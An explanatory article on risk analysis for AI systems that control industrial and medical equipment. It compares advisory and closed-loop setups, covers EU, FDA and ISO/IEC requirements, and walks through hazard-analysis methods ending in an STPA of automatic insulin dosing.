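# Risk analysis for AI systems that control industrial or medical equipment

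## How AI controls equipment, and what a risk analysis is

Risk analysis for AI systems that control equipment is the study of how such a system could injure people or damage property, how likely and how serious each harm would be, and what could prevent it. The equipment includes chillers, machine tools and robots in industry, and infusion pumps, ventilators and radiotherapy machines in medicine. Engineers analysed the risks of automatic control long before AI, but an AI controller's behaviour comes from training data instead of rules that an engineer wrote.

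Much of the analysis depends on whether a person decides to act on the AI's output before it affects the equipment. In a controlling system, the output changes what the equipment does without a person approving each output. In an advisory system, a person receives the output and decides whether to act on it. The same model can be used in either kind of system. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review of heating and cooling control, describes software that sends optimised temperature targets straight to a building's controllers. Where policy restricts automation, owners can apply such targets by hand.

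### The control loop and the model's place in it

Automatic control runs in a loop. A sensor measures a quantity, and a controller compares the measurement with a target and computes a command. An actuator, such as a valve, pump or motor, turns the command into a physical effect. The process (a room, a chemical reactor, a patient) responds, the sensor measures the response, and the cycle repeats. Engineers call the loop closed when measurements set the next command without a person intervening.

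Medical devices follow the same scheme. In the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), the patient's body is the process being controlled. For example, an anaesthesia machine can measure the anaesthetic in exhaled breath and adjust the amount the patient inhales.

Feedback corrects many errors automatically. If a pump delivers slightly too little, the next measurement falls short of the target and the next command is larger. But a sensor that reads too high causes repeated commands in the wrong direction. A nurse who saw the same faulty reading on a monitor might notice that the patient looked well. This is one reason why analyzing each part separately is not enough for a closed loop. FDA warns that a sensor accurate enough to use alone may not be accurate enough inside the loop.

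An AI model can enter the control loop at several points, and it can replace the controller entirely. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learning robots, describes vision–language–action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into robot actions. The agent in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (2026) learned by trial and error in a simulated house, then set both the heating valve openings and the supply water temperature in the real one.

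Alternatively, the model chooses the target, or setpoint, and a conventional controller pursues it. Vakhnovskyi (2026), in *IOGRUCloud*, gives a vendor's account of such a system in more than 30 commercial greenhouses and indoor farms. Its main target is the vapour pressure deficit (VPD), a measure of how strongly the air draws water from the plants. With air temperature T in °C and relative humidity RH in per cent, the deficit in kilopascals is

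VPD = 0.61094 × exp(17.625 T / (T + 243.04)) × (1 − RH/100).

Many pairs of temperature and humidity give the same vapor pressure deficit. For example, 25 °C at 62% and 27 °C at 66% both give about 1.2 kPa. A neural network picks the pair that needs the least energy, and ordinary PID controllers use those values as setpoints, computing each correction from the size, persistence and rate of change of the error. A second small network adjusts how strongly the PID controllers react, an influence that an analyst would miss by examining only the setpoints.

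A conventional controller between an AI model and the equipment offers some protection. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025), a home-heating trial, the researchers had no access to the heat pump's internal logic and could send only setpoints, so the manufacturer's logic still controlled the machinery directly. This protection is only partial because a PID controller tracks a harmful setpoint as accurately as a good one.

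Further from the hardware, a model can plan steps that other software carries out. The language-model agent in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025) proposes setpoint changes or moves from one plant state to another, and a detailed simulation tests each proposal before it reaches the real plant. *GLLM* (2025) presents a language model that writes machine-tool programs from plain-language instructions. In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies place language models mostly in business networks and other machine-learning models nearer the equipment. They advise that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for a plant.

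### From advice to closed-loop control

There is a range of arrangements between pure advice and closed-loop control. *Automation* (2003), a design standard from the US Federal Aviation Administration, lists ten levels. At the lowest, the system offers no help. At higher levels it presents options, then suggests a single action, then carries out that action if the user approves. Above that, it acts unless the user vetoes the action within a limited time. At the levels just below the top, it acts and may or may not inform anyone afterwards. At the top, it acts with no human intervention.

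When an AI system only gives advice, nothing happens until a person acts on it. At its advisory level, the greenhouse platform might recommend lowering the night temperature by 1.5 °C, and give a reason, the number of comparable growing cycles behind the suggestion (23) and a confidence score (76%). The grower can take as long as the crop allows to decide, and can reject a mistaken recommendation. There are few enough decisions for a person to handle in a working day.

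When an action takes effect unless someone rejects it, operators have only the length of the veto window to react. An operator who is busy with another alarm in effect approves the command by not responding. The system can also issue more commands than anyone reads.

In a closed loop, the time to react is the time between a wrong command and the harm it causes, minus the time it takes someone to notice the error. People notice an error by its effects, such as a room that is too warm, an alarm, or a patient who feels faint. CISA warns that where AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) describes direct supervision as impossible once systems act faster than people can react. That is true of a robot correcting its grip, but much less so of a building that takes an hour to warm up.

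The number of decisions changes most. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2022 trial in which a learned controller sent setpoints to the cooling plants of two commercial buildings every five minutes. That is 288 decisions a day, and a person who spent one minute on each would need almost five hours. If one setpoint in 10,000 were wrong, the controller would send a wrong one about every five weeks. At the same error rate, a robot that received ten commands a second would receive about 86 wrong ones a day. Most would do no harm, but nobody could read the commands fast enough to screen them.

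A person can also approve a whole run of commands at once. *Status of Accelerator Automation in the Community* (2026) describes particle accelerators whose operators start an optimisation routine, which then adjusts many settings by itself. The operators approve the run but not the individual settings, so the routine counts as a controlling system in a risk analysis.

For tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, FAA recommends that automation go no further than suggesting an action. CISA likewise advises plant owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop. FDA gives more weight to the harm of waiting for a person. Automatic adjustment can reduce under- and overdosing, and it can deliver treatment when manual control would be too slow. The agency also lists what users lose to automation, including awareness of the patient's condition and, in time, the skill to step in. A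 comparison of advice and automatic control therefore has to include the harm that delay and human error would cause, and the safer choice can differ between a ventilator and a greenhouse.

### What machine-directed outputs look like

A machine-directed output is meant for equipment or other software, and people do not normally read it before it takes effect. The temperature in the table is typical of the heat-pump trial, and the other values are illustrative.

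| Output | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature setpoint | 34.0 | A heat pump warms its supply water to 34 °C |
| Insulin dose command | 0.15 | A pump infuses 0.15 units over the next five minutes |
| Leaf positions of a radiotherapy collimator | −12.5, 18.0 | Two metal leaves move to leave a gap of 30.5 mm for the beam |
| Machine-tool code (G-code) | G1 X50 Y20 Z-2 F300 | A cutting tool moves in a straight line to the given coordinates at 300 mm a minute |
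| Robot model's action | 0.012, −0.004, −0.031, 0, 0.02, −0.10, 1 | A gripper shifts by three distances, turns by three angles and opens |

People cannot make sense of some of these outputs by reading them. A reader can't picture the movement from the seven robot numbers, and whether the third is right depends on where the cup is. A collimator uses many pairs of leaves to shape the beam to the outline of a tumour. The positions of one pair are easy to read, but 60 pairs in 100 successive beam shapes make 12,000 numbers for one treatment.

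An insulin command is different because an experienced patient could judge whether 0.15 units is reasonable. But the patient can't check every command, because a new one arrives every five minutes, even during sleep.

A person can read machine-tool code well before it runs and still not see what it will cause. *Correct-by-Construction G-Code Generation* (2026) points out that code with perfect syntax that matches the intended shape can still drive the tool into an obstacle. Someone may have moved a clamp or loaded a larger block of metal, and the code would not show it. Similarly, a setpoint of 27 °C looks harmless to a reader who does not know that a cooling unit has failed.

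AI systems that only give advice in plain language also need a risk analysis. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for testing industrial advisory systems, recommends judging the proposed action separately from the diagnosis. A system can correctly explain why a pump is overheating and still recommend an action that the plant's procedures forbid. Having a person review the output helps only if that person has the facts needed to judge it.

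### Hazard, harm and risk

Medicine has a well-settled basic vocabulary for risk analysis. The international standard ISO 14971, *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019), gives definitions that also suit industrial equipment. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. A hazardous situation exists when people, property or the environment are exposed to a hazard. System-safety engineers often also use "hazard" to mean a dangerous state of the system, such as a heated vessel with its relief valve shut.

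Risk combines the severity of a harm, meaning how bad it would be, with its probability. In the insulin example, too much insulin is the hazard, and a sleeping patient connected to a pump whose glucose sensor reads too high is in a hazardous situation. The harm might be a seizure. To assess the risk, analysts need the probability of the seizure, not just the model's error rate. They often split this probability into the probability that the hazardous situation arises and the probability that it then leads to harm. A model that errs often can create less risk than one that errs rarely if other equipment catches only the first model's errors.

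### The sequence of a risk analysis

ISO defines risk analysis as identifying hazards and estimating their risks. Risk evaluation compares those risks with criteria for what is acceptable, and risk management covers the whole cycle, including controls and later monitoring. In everyday usage, people often call all of it risk analysis.

A risk analysis starts with the intended use, including the equipment, people and surroundings involved. The analyst then adds reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use that the manufacturer did not intend but that can result from readily predictable behaviour. For example, a grower might leave a controller tuned for one crop running on another. For a learned controller, the intended use should also state the conditions that its training covered. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) reports that a learned controller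 beat a champion drone pilot by half a second, but that human champions easily outperformed such controllers after the organisers slightly changed the track. For medical devices, FDA asks manufacturers to explain how the patients in the training data represent those the device will treat.

The next step is to identify the hazards and their causes, which FDA groups by origin. Some causes originate in the patient, whose response to a drug may change with a meal or another medicine. Others originate in the device, such as a lost connection or a pump that delivers less than the algorithm commanded. The rest come from how people use the device, including trusting the automation too much. An advisory version of the same product shares many of these causes, but a person has a chance to intervene before a wrong output leads to a wrong dose.

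The analyst then estimates the probability and severity of each harm and compares the estimated risk with criteria set in advance. ISO requires manufacturers to set these criteria but does not specify what level of risk is acceptable. Trevino explains in a plain-language account of the standard that an acceptable risk remains as residual risk, while an unacceptable one needs risk control.

The preferred way to control a risk is safer design, because no one has to guard against a hazard that the design removes. Protective devices come second, and warnings, instructions and training come last. On the greenhouse platform, for example, a design that gave the model no way to change the hours of light would prevent it from setting them wrongly. As a protective measure, the platform keeps automatic temperature changes within 2 °C of the grower's recipe. A limit tied to the previous setpoint instead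 would let small changes add up. The weakest control would be a manual that told growers to check the temperature every morning.

Alarms don't fit neatly into this order. Course notes from RCET, an Indian engineering college, list low-battery alerts alongside interlocks, ahead of written cautions and training. But an interlock physically or electronically blocks a dangerous action even if no one is watching, while an alarm works only if someone hears it, understands it and still has time to act. In a fast closed loop, an alarm may therefore protect no better than a written caution.

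After adding controls, the analyst estimates the remaining risk and looks for new risks that the controls create. An automatic shutoff on an infusion pump prevents an overdose, but it also interrupts a drug that the patient may need. The manufacturer then judges the remaining risks together, weighing them against the benefits where necessary.

Monitoring continues for as long as the equipment is in use. CISA warns that changes to a production process can make an AI model less accurate, and the FDA asks manufacturers to watch for changes in the components they buy and in the drugs that a device delivers. A new model of sensor or a reformulated drug can invalidate the earlier estimates even if nobody has changed the AI.

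## What laws and standards require of systems that act and systems that advise

Many jurisdictions require some form of risk analysis, and how much depends on the product. European law classifies an AI system in a product mainly by its purpose and by what would happen if it failed. In US medical law, the requirements depend partly on whether a clinician can check the reasons behind a recommendation. As a result, the law places heavy requirements on some systems that only advise and few AI-specific requirements on some that control equipment directly.

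### The European test for high-risk AI in products

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. AI in a product is high-risk if it meets two conditions. First, it must be a product, or a safety component of one, covered by a product-safety law listed in the Act's Annex I. These include laws on machinery, lifts, pressure equipment, gas appliances and medical devices. Second, that law must require a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside organisation checks that the product meets the legal requirements.

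The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, amended the definition of a safety component. A component qualifies if it performs a safety function, which now means that it is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to people's health and safety or to property. It also qualifies if its failure or malfunction endangers people or property, whatever its purpose.

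A new Article 6(1a) excludes AI that is "solely used for non-safety related aspects" of performance optimisation, automation, convenience and similar functions. Article 6(1b) overrides this exclusion for any system whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety. A controller that only saves energy is therefore still a safety component if its failure could injure someone.

The rules are less clear about damage to property. The definition mentions property, but Article 6(1b) mentions only health and safety. An optimiser that could wreck an unattended furnace without hurting anyone fits the definition, but its manufacturer could argue that Article 6(1a) excludes it and that Article 6(1b) does not reverse that exclusion.

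The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) compare two kinds of heating software. One tunes combustion in a household gas appliance to save energy. It is a safety component if the appliance's design means that a failure could produce carbon monoxide or cause an explosion or fire, even though saving energy is not a safety function. The other learns a household's habits and schedules the heating. It is not a safety component if its failure would cause only discomfort or a higher bill.

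The reference to the appliance's design gives manufacturers a reason to add independent protection. If a conventional sensor shuts off the gas when it detects carbon monoxide, whatever the AI commands, the manufacturer could argue that a failure of the AI no longer endangers anyone. The manufacturer would need a hazard analysis to support this argument. The draft does not settle how much protection would be enough, but it names system architecture and failure modes as key evidence.

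The Commission counts wrong outputs, delays, gradual loss of accuracy and complete loss of function as failures. The danger from a failure must be more than theoretical. The Commission's examples include software that decides where to spray chemicals on a field and software that times a lift's doors. The door software may be there only to make the lift efficient, but it could injure a passenger. The draft normally leaves out software that optimises irrigation.

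Neither part of the definition depends on whether a person approves the output. Software that only tells a technician that a brake is worn can perform a safety function, because the European Commission counts detecting a need for maintenance as one when neglecting it could hurt someone. A person's approval matters more for an optimiser, because the draft considers how much influence the AI has over a hazard, and advice that an operator can reject usually has less influence than a command.

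### Why some controllers fall outside the high-risk category

Many industrial controllers are not high-risk, because no law requires an outside assessment of the machine they control. The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) lists the machines and components subject to stricter assessment. The list includes certain saws and presses, as well as systems with "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure a safety function, but it does not include industrial robots as such.

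A learned camera system that stops a robot when someone walks into its cell is on the list, so it can be high-risk under the AI Act. The learned model that moves the robot's arm in the same cell may not be, although the arm could hit the person. The manufacturer must still assess the risk of the whole machine under general machinery law, but can't rely on the AI Act's classification to identify the danger from the arm.

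Makers of some machines on the list may assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards, which are European standards that give a presumption of compliance with the law. The Commission's draft still treats these machines as meeting the outside-assessment condition. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) describes this as a broad reading that covers more systems than businesses may have assumed. Under the amended Act, however, high-risk status alone does not oblige a manufacturer to use an outside assessor where the product law offers a choice.

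The draft dates from May 2026 and quotes the definition of a safety component from before the July amendment. The Commission intends to adopt the final guidelines by the end of the year, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, an article by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) covered other AI Act guidance on 24 November but mentioned no final version of these guidelines. Even the final version will not be binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the general part notes (European Commission, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI*, 2026).

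### What high-risk status requires

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, control the quality of its training data, document the system and make it keep logs. The system must be accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose. The Act ranks risk controls in much the same order as ISO 14971.

People must also be able to oversee the system. Among other things, they should be able to halt it with a stop button or similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state, where the equipment causes no unacceptable risk. This works for a machine tool that can stop cutting, but it is harder to apply to a ventilator, because a patient who cannot breathe unaided is not safe with the machine off. A ventilator therefore needs a simpler mode of ventilation to fall back on.

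These duties will apply to AI in products from 2 August 2028. The European Union postponed them partly because the supporting standards were late.

### Machinery moves to its own law

Annex I lists products in two sections. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products in Section A. For products in Section B, lawmakers write corresponding requirements into each sector's law. The July 2026 amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B.

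Machines still go through the same high-risk test, but the resulting duties will come from the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must add them through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers from the European Parliament and the Council. These rules must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including quality management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. They must apply by 2 August 2028. The AI Act's own duties for AI in products would not have started before that date, so the change will leave a gap only if the Commission is late, in which case the AI Act's requirements will not fill it.

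A 2006 directive governs new machinery until 20 January 2027, when the Machinery Regulation replaces it. The regulation contains some rules for machines that learn or act with varying autonomy. The control system must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover hazards that the manufacturer can foresee arising as the machine's behaviour evolves. Where software ensures a safety function, the machine must record data on its safety-related decisions.

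A rule about movement space works well for a robot because an engineer can draw a boundary and test whether the arm ever crosses it. It gives much less protection against a bad temperature command to a stationary oven. The term "self-evolving" is also disputable. A manufacturer might argue that a neural network that stops learning before sale does not evolve, although its behaviour is just as hard to predict from its code.

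The argument for the move is that manufacturers would otherwise have to satisfy two overlapping laws for the same machine. These could impose separate requirements for risk management and documentation, written with different products in mind. A law designed for machinery can also be more specific about guards, movement and emergency stops. The European Union gives the possible overlap as its reason. But the same regulation describes the AI Act as complementing product law "without duplicating" it, and notes that manufacturers may already include AI risks in their existing risk and quality systems. The move may therefore save them less work than it seems to.

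Trade unions may object that workers could lose protections that depend on employers' duties. Article 26 of the AI Act requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. The delegated acts do not have to reflect Article 26, and the Machinery Regulation mainly binds makers and sellers of machines. Older EU workplace-safety law limits the loss because it still requires employers to consult workers about new technology, but it does not replace the AI Act's more specific duties, such as assigning competent people to oversee the system.

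### Medical devices stay under both laws

Medical devices remain in Section A, so a high-risk medical AI system will have to meet both the AI Act and medical device law. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview names AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example of a high-risk safety component. The organisation that assesses the device will check the AI requirements at the same time, so manufacturers will not need a separate assessment.

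To reduce duplication, the European Union also lets the Commission limit particular AI Act requirements where device law already gives equivalent or better protection, as long as overall protection does not fall. The Commission must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. In December 2025 it had proposed moving medical devices to Section B as well, as part of a wider reform of device law, but the July 2026 regulation did not move them.

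Medical device law distinguishes between acting and advising. It puts devices in classes from I to III according to risk. A treatment device is in class III if it has a built-in diagnostic function that largely determines how it manages the patient, and the law gives closed-loop systems as an example. Software that informs a clinician's decisions is usually in class IIa, but it rises to IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Advisory software can therefore be in the same class as a closed-loop system if its errors could do as much harm. Devices in classes IIa, IIb and III need an outside assessment, so most medical AI that gives treatment advice also meets that condition of the high-risk test.

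### The US exemption for advice that a clinician can check

In the United States, some software that supports clinical decisions is not legally a medical device, so FDA does not review it. The agency revised its guidance on the exemption, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, in January 2026. To qualify, software must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, signals or patterns of sensor readings.
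- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that he or she does not rely primarily on them.

For example, a program might suggest a different blood-pressure drug based on a patient's diagnoses and latest test results, and show the guideline it applied. A doctor can check this reasoning, so the program may be exempt. A program that suggests insulin doses from a continuous glucose monitor is a device even if a doctor approves every dose, because it analyses a stream of sensor readings. Software that advises patients directly is not exempt either.

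FDA also considers how much time the clinician has. Software for emergencies is unlikely to qualify, because a clinician who must act at once may not be able to review the basis for a recommendation. The 2026 revision is more lenient than the previous version toward software that offers only one recommendation. FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

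A controlling system cannot meet the condition on independent review, because nobody reviews each output before it takes effect. Exempt software would therefore become a regulated device if it were connected directly to a pump, even if the model did not change.

### US requirements for medical closed loops

FDA's 2023 guidance on physiologic closed-loop control recommends that manufacturers test how the whole loop performs despite differences between patients, delays, and disturbances such as a patient's movement. They can do some of this testing with computer models of patients, if they show that the models are good enough for the purpose. The guidance also recommends a fallback mode in which, after a fault, the device delivers treatment in a simpler way or hands control to the clinician. The handover needs testing too, because a clinician may have only seconds to understand what the device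 was doing.

Guidance is not binding, but FDA can set mandatory "special controls" for a type of device. It has done so for interoperable automated glycemic controllers, which calculate insulin doses and command a connected pump to deliver them. The controller, sensor and pump may come from three companies. The controller's manufacturer must supply clinical data that represent the intended patients and uses. It must specify which sensors and pumps are good enough to connect, and show that treatment stays safe when communication drops out and when it resumes. It must also trace each hazard to a risk control and show that the control works in the finished device.

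The rule on lost communication addresses a problem that advisory software mostly doesn't have. If a dose recommendation never reaches the screen, a patient can work out the dose another way, but a pump that never receives a command to stop may keep infusing insulin. Resending a dose command can also cause harm, because a pump that receives it twice might deliver the dose twice.

The United States places these insulin controllers in class II, the middle of its three classes, while European law uses closed-loop systems as an example of its highest class. A device's class is therefore a poor substitute for an estimate of its risk. The classes have different legal effects, so the difference does not mean that one regulator considers the device more dangerous than the other does.

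A learned controller may also need updates after approval. Normally, a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness needs a new submission to FDA. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer get certain changes approved in advance. The plan describes the changes, how they will be made and tested, and their likely benefits and risks. For example, a manufacturer might plan to retrain an insulin controller on new data and release the update only if simulated patients spend no more time with dangerously low glucose than before. The AI Act has a similar provision for changes that a provider specifies at the first assessment.

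In January 2025 FDA issued a broader draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. In it, FDA asks manufacturers to describe the model, its training data and its tests on separate data, to report performance in different patient groups, and to explain how they will monitor the device in use. FDA published the draft for comment only, so manufacturers should check for a final version before relying on its details.

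### Standards for AI in safety functions

Laws usually leave the technical detail to standards. In industry, the main ones concern functional safety, which is the part of safety that depends on control and protection systems working correctly. Engineers wrote most of them for software whose behaviour follows from rules that a reviewer can read. ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), is a technical report on how far the same methods can work for AI. It sorts uses of AI by their relation to a safety function:

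| Usage level | Role of the AI | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, and can make its decisions automatically | A camera model stops a robot when a person comes near |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, but cannot make its decisions automatically | A model checks a safety sensor for signs of wear |
| B1, B2 | Helps engineers develop a safety-related system, with (B1) or without (B2) automated decisions in the function it helps to develop | A model generates or tests code for an emergency stop |
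| C | Not part of a safety function, but can affect one indirectly | An optimiser runs a reactor close to its pressure limit |
| D | Not part of a safety function, and separated well enough not to affect one | A model forecasts next month's demand for spare parts |

Most of the controlling systems in the previous section would be at level C or D, since they save energy or do other useful work while something else provides protection. An optimiser with no connection to a reactor's emergency shutdown can still be at level C. If it keeps the pressure near the limit, the shutdown system has to act more often, and each extra demand is another chance for it to fail. An advisory system can be at level C for the same reason, if operators follow its advice to run close to the limit.

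The technical report also sorts AI technology into three classes. For Class I, engineers can apply existing functional-safety standards, as they might for a small decision tree whose every branch they can check. For Class II, those standards are not enough on their own, but engineers can identify additional methods that provide the missing evidence. For Class III, they cannot identify suitable methods. The class depends on what engineers know as well as on the model, so better methods of analysis could move a technology from Class III to Class II.

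ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains no requirements to conform to. ISO/IEC TS 22440, which was still in draft in 2025, is meant to have separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. A technical specification can set requirements, but it has less consensus behind it than an international standard. Engineers still disagree about whether AI should perform safety functions at all.

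Since 2007, IEC 60601-1-10 has set requirements for developing medical closed-loop controllers, which adjust treatment according to measurements of the patient. The manufacturer must describe the controller's response, including how far it overshoots a target and how long it takes to settle. The manufacturer must also consider how patients differ and provide a fallback mode. The standard is not limited to a particular type of algorithm, so it can apply to a learned controller. However, a few measured responses reveal less about a neural network, which might react sharply to an unusual combination of inputs, than about a simple controller, which behaves similarly under similar conditions. ISO/TS 24971-2 adds guidance on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning in medical devices.

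### Security guidance for industrial plants

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partner agencies is voluntary and mainly about security. It separates passive AI, which analyses plant data without changing the process, from active AI, which can influence control. For example, a passive system might predict that a pump is about to fail, while an active one might slow the pump down. This is close to the distinction between advisory and controlling systems, though a passive system can still cause harm if operators trust a wrong prediction.

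Whether an AI system is active or passive affects how a plant should connect it. A passive system needs data from the plant but no way to send commands back. The agencies therefore favour designs that push data out to the AI without giving it lasting access to the control network. An attacker who takes over such a system can mislead the operators but cannot open a valve through it. An active system needs a path for its commands, which an attacker could also use.

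The agencies hold the plant's owners and operators responsible for safety, whatever the AI vendor promises. They advise keeping a person in the loop for active control and having a way to continue without the AI if it fails. They also advise against letting language models make safety decisions. This applies even if the model only recommends an action, because an operator in an emergency may not have time to check a fluent but wrong explanation.

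### What each regime asks

| Regime | Controlling system | Advisory system |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | High-risk if its failure would endanger health and safety and product law requires an outside assessment | Same test; warning of danger can itself be a safety function |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space; stricter assessment if machine learning ensures a safety function | Few AI-specific duties unless the advice serves a safety function |
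| EU medical device law | Class III for closed loops that largely determine treatment | Usually class IIa or higher, depending on the harm a wrong decision could cause |
| FDA | Regulated as a device; automated insulin dosing has mandatory special controls | Exempt if a clinician can review the basis and the software meets the other conditions |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 (no requirements) | Level A1 if it performs a safety function, otherwise usually C or D | Usually level C or D, depending on whether the advice can affect a safety function |
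| IEC 60601-1-10 | Documented response and a fallback mode | Outside its scope |
| CISA guidance (voluntary) | A person in the loop and a way to run without the AI | No path for commands into the plant; operators remain responsible |

### What conformity shows about safety

Conformity is evidence that a manufacturer looked for hazards, chose controls and documented the results for one design and one intended use. Where the law requires an outside assessor, it also shows that someone without a stake in the sale examined at least part of the work. For an insulin controller in the United States, conformity includes clinical data on the device itself, which is much stronger evidence than well-organised documentation.

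Conformity does not show how often the equipment will cause harm. None of the AI-specific rules described here sets a maximum rate of injuries or dangerous commands. ISO 14971 allows manufacturers to choose their own criteria for acceptable risk, so two manufacturers could both conform while using different criteria.

The standards behind the European rules are also incomplete. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports only one published harmonised standard for high-risk AI. That standard covers quality management, so it can help an assessor judge how a company works but not whether a particular valve command is safe.

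The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems may not apply to older designs. If a manufacturer lawfully sells even one unit of a high-risk model before the requirements start to apply, it can keep selling new units of that model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. A hospital could therefore buy a new closed-loop device in 2030 that nobody had assessed against the Act, although the device would still have to meet medical device law.

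A system can fall outside the high-risk category and still be dangerous. The model that moves a robot arm can be outside the category because industrial robots are not on the list of machines that need stricter assessment. Also, most product assessments take place before anyone installs the equipment. A greenhouse controller might meet every requirement when it leaves the factory but become dangerous when a grower connects it to a burner that adds carbon dioxide to the air, because a wrong command could then suffocate someone. Only an analysis of that greenhouse would reveal the hazard.

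## Finding the hazards, step by step

A manufacturer can carry out every required step of a risk analysis and still miss a hazard. Established methods for finding hazards differ mainly in whether they start from a part that fails, an unwanted event, a quantity that departs from its intended value, or a command that is wrong for the situation. The choice of method matters for AI because a learned model can send a dangerous command even when nothing has broken.

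The main example is an automatic insulin system for a person with type 1 diabetes, whose body makes little or no insulin. A sensor under the skin measures glucose, an AI model computes a dose every five minutes, and a pump delivers it without human approval. Too much insulin causes hypoglycaemia, or low blood glucose, which can lead to seizures, unconsciousness and death. Too little lets glucose rise and can cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood.

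### Four places to start

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst asks how each part of a system could fail and traces the effects up to the system as a whole. If an insulin pump's tubing kinks, for instance, the flow stops, glucose rises, and the patient may develop ketoacidosis. Analysts usually score each failure mode for severity, probability and difficulty of detection, and multiply the scores to get a risk priority number.

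In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) rated risks in a car's collision-avoidance system by multiplying three scores from 1 to 5. A software defect that prevented the switch from automatic to manual braking scored 5 × 4 × 4 = 80. An attacker impersonating a measuring device scored only 5 × 1 × 3 = 15 because the attack seemed very unlikely. The paper gives this as an example of a misleading number. FMEA also considers one cause at a time, so it can miss a harm that needs two faults together.

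Fault tree analysis starts with the unwanted event, such as a large overdose, and works back to its causes. The analyst draws the causes as a tree connected by logic gates. An OR gate means that any one of the causes below it is enough, and an AND gate means that they must all occur together, as when the AI commands too much insulin and the pump's dose limit also fails. A cut set is a combination of basic events that is sufficient to cause the unwanted event, so a cut set with only one member is a single fault that can cause the accident. Fault trees are less useful for the inside of a neural network, because the analyst has no broken parts to list below "the AI commands too much insulin".

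A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) begins with what the designers intended. A team, typically five or six people and a leader, takes a process variable such as flow or temperature and applies guide words to it: no, more, less, reverse, early, late. For example, the team applies "more" to insulin flow by asking what could cause a higher flow and what would follow. The method became popular in chemical plants, but it works just as well on a number that an AI sends to a pump.

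In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), engineers begin with a controller, which can be software or a person, and ask when its commands would be dangerous. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) treats safety as keeping the system's behaviour within limits, whether or not any part fails. Engineers can start the analysis before choosing any sensors or valves.

### An STPA of automatic insulin dosing

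Leveson and Thomas divide the work into four steps. The simplified example below takes most of its medical facts from *A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas* (Blauw, Keith-Hynes and colleagues, 2016), written when no artificial pancreas was yet on sale.

In the first step, the analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them:

- Loss L-1: the patient dies or suffers a serious injury.
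- Loss L-2: the patient's health declines because glucose stays too high for years.
- Hazard H-1: the patient has more active insulin than the body needs (can lead to L-1).
- Hazard H-2: the patient has less active insulin than the body needs (can lead to L-1 and L-2).

A hazard in STPA is a state of the whole system that leads to a loss under the worst conditions. For example, the patient might be driving when glucose falls, and the designers can't control that. The list leaves out "Sensor failure" because it is a cause, and naming causes this early would narrow the search. Each hazard also gives a constraint on the system. For H-1, active insulin must not exceed what the body needs, and if it does, the system must detect this and help the patient recover.

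The second step is to draw a diagram of who controls what. The AI commands the pump and receives glucose readings and the pump's reports of the units it delivered. The patient announces meals, pauses the system, and replaces the sensor and tubing. A clinician sets the glucose target and dose limits. The manufacturer is included because it releases new versions of the model. Drawing the diagram can reveal a gap. For example, exercise lowers glucose, but the AI has no input showing that the patient is about to go for a run. A heart-rate sensor would detect the run only after it had begun, which is too late to reduce the insulin already in the body.

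In the third step, the analysts look for unsafe control actions. In this example, the AI can set doses and suspend delivery for any length of time. The analysts record each unsafe action with its controller, type of error, command, context and hazard. The context is essential because a dose of 0.15 units is neither safe nor unsafe by itself. The context must describe the patient's actual state, not the AI's estimate of it.

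| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The AI does not command insulin while glucose is rising after a meal | H-2 |
| Given | The AI commands insulin while glucose is falling and earlier doses are still active | H-1 |
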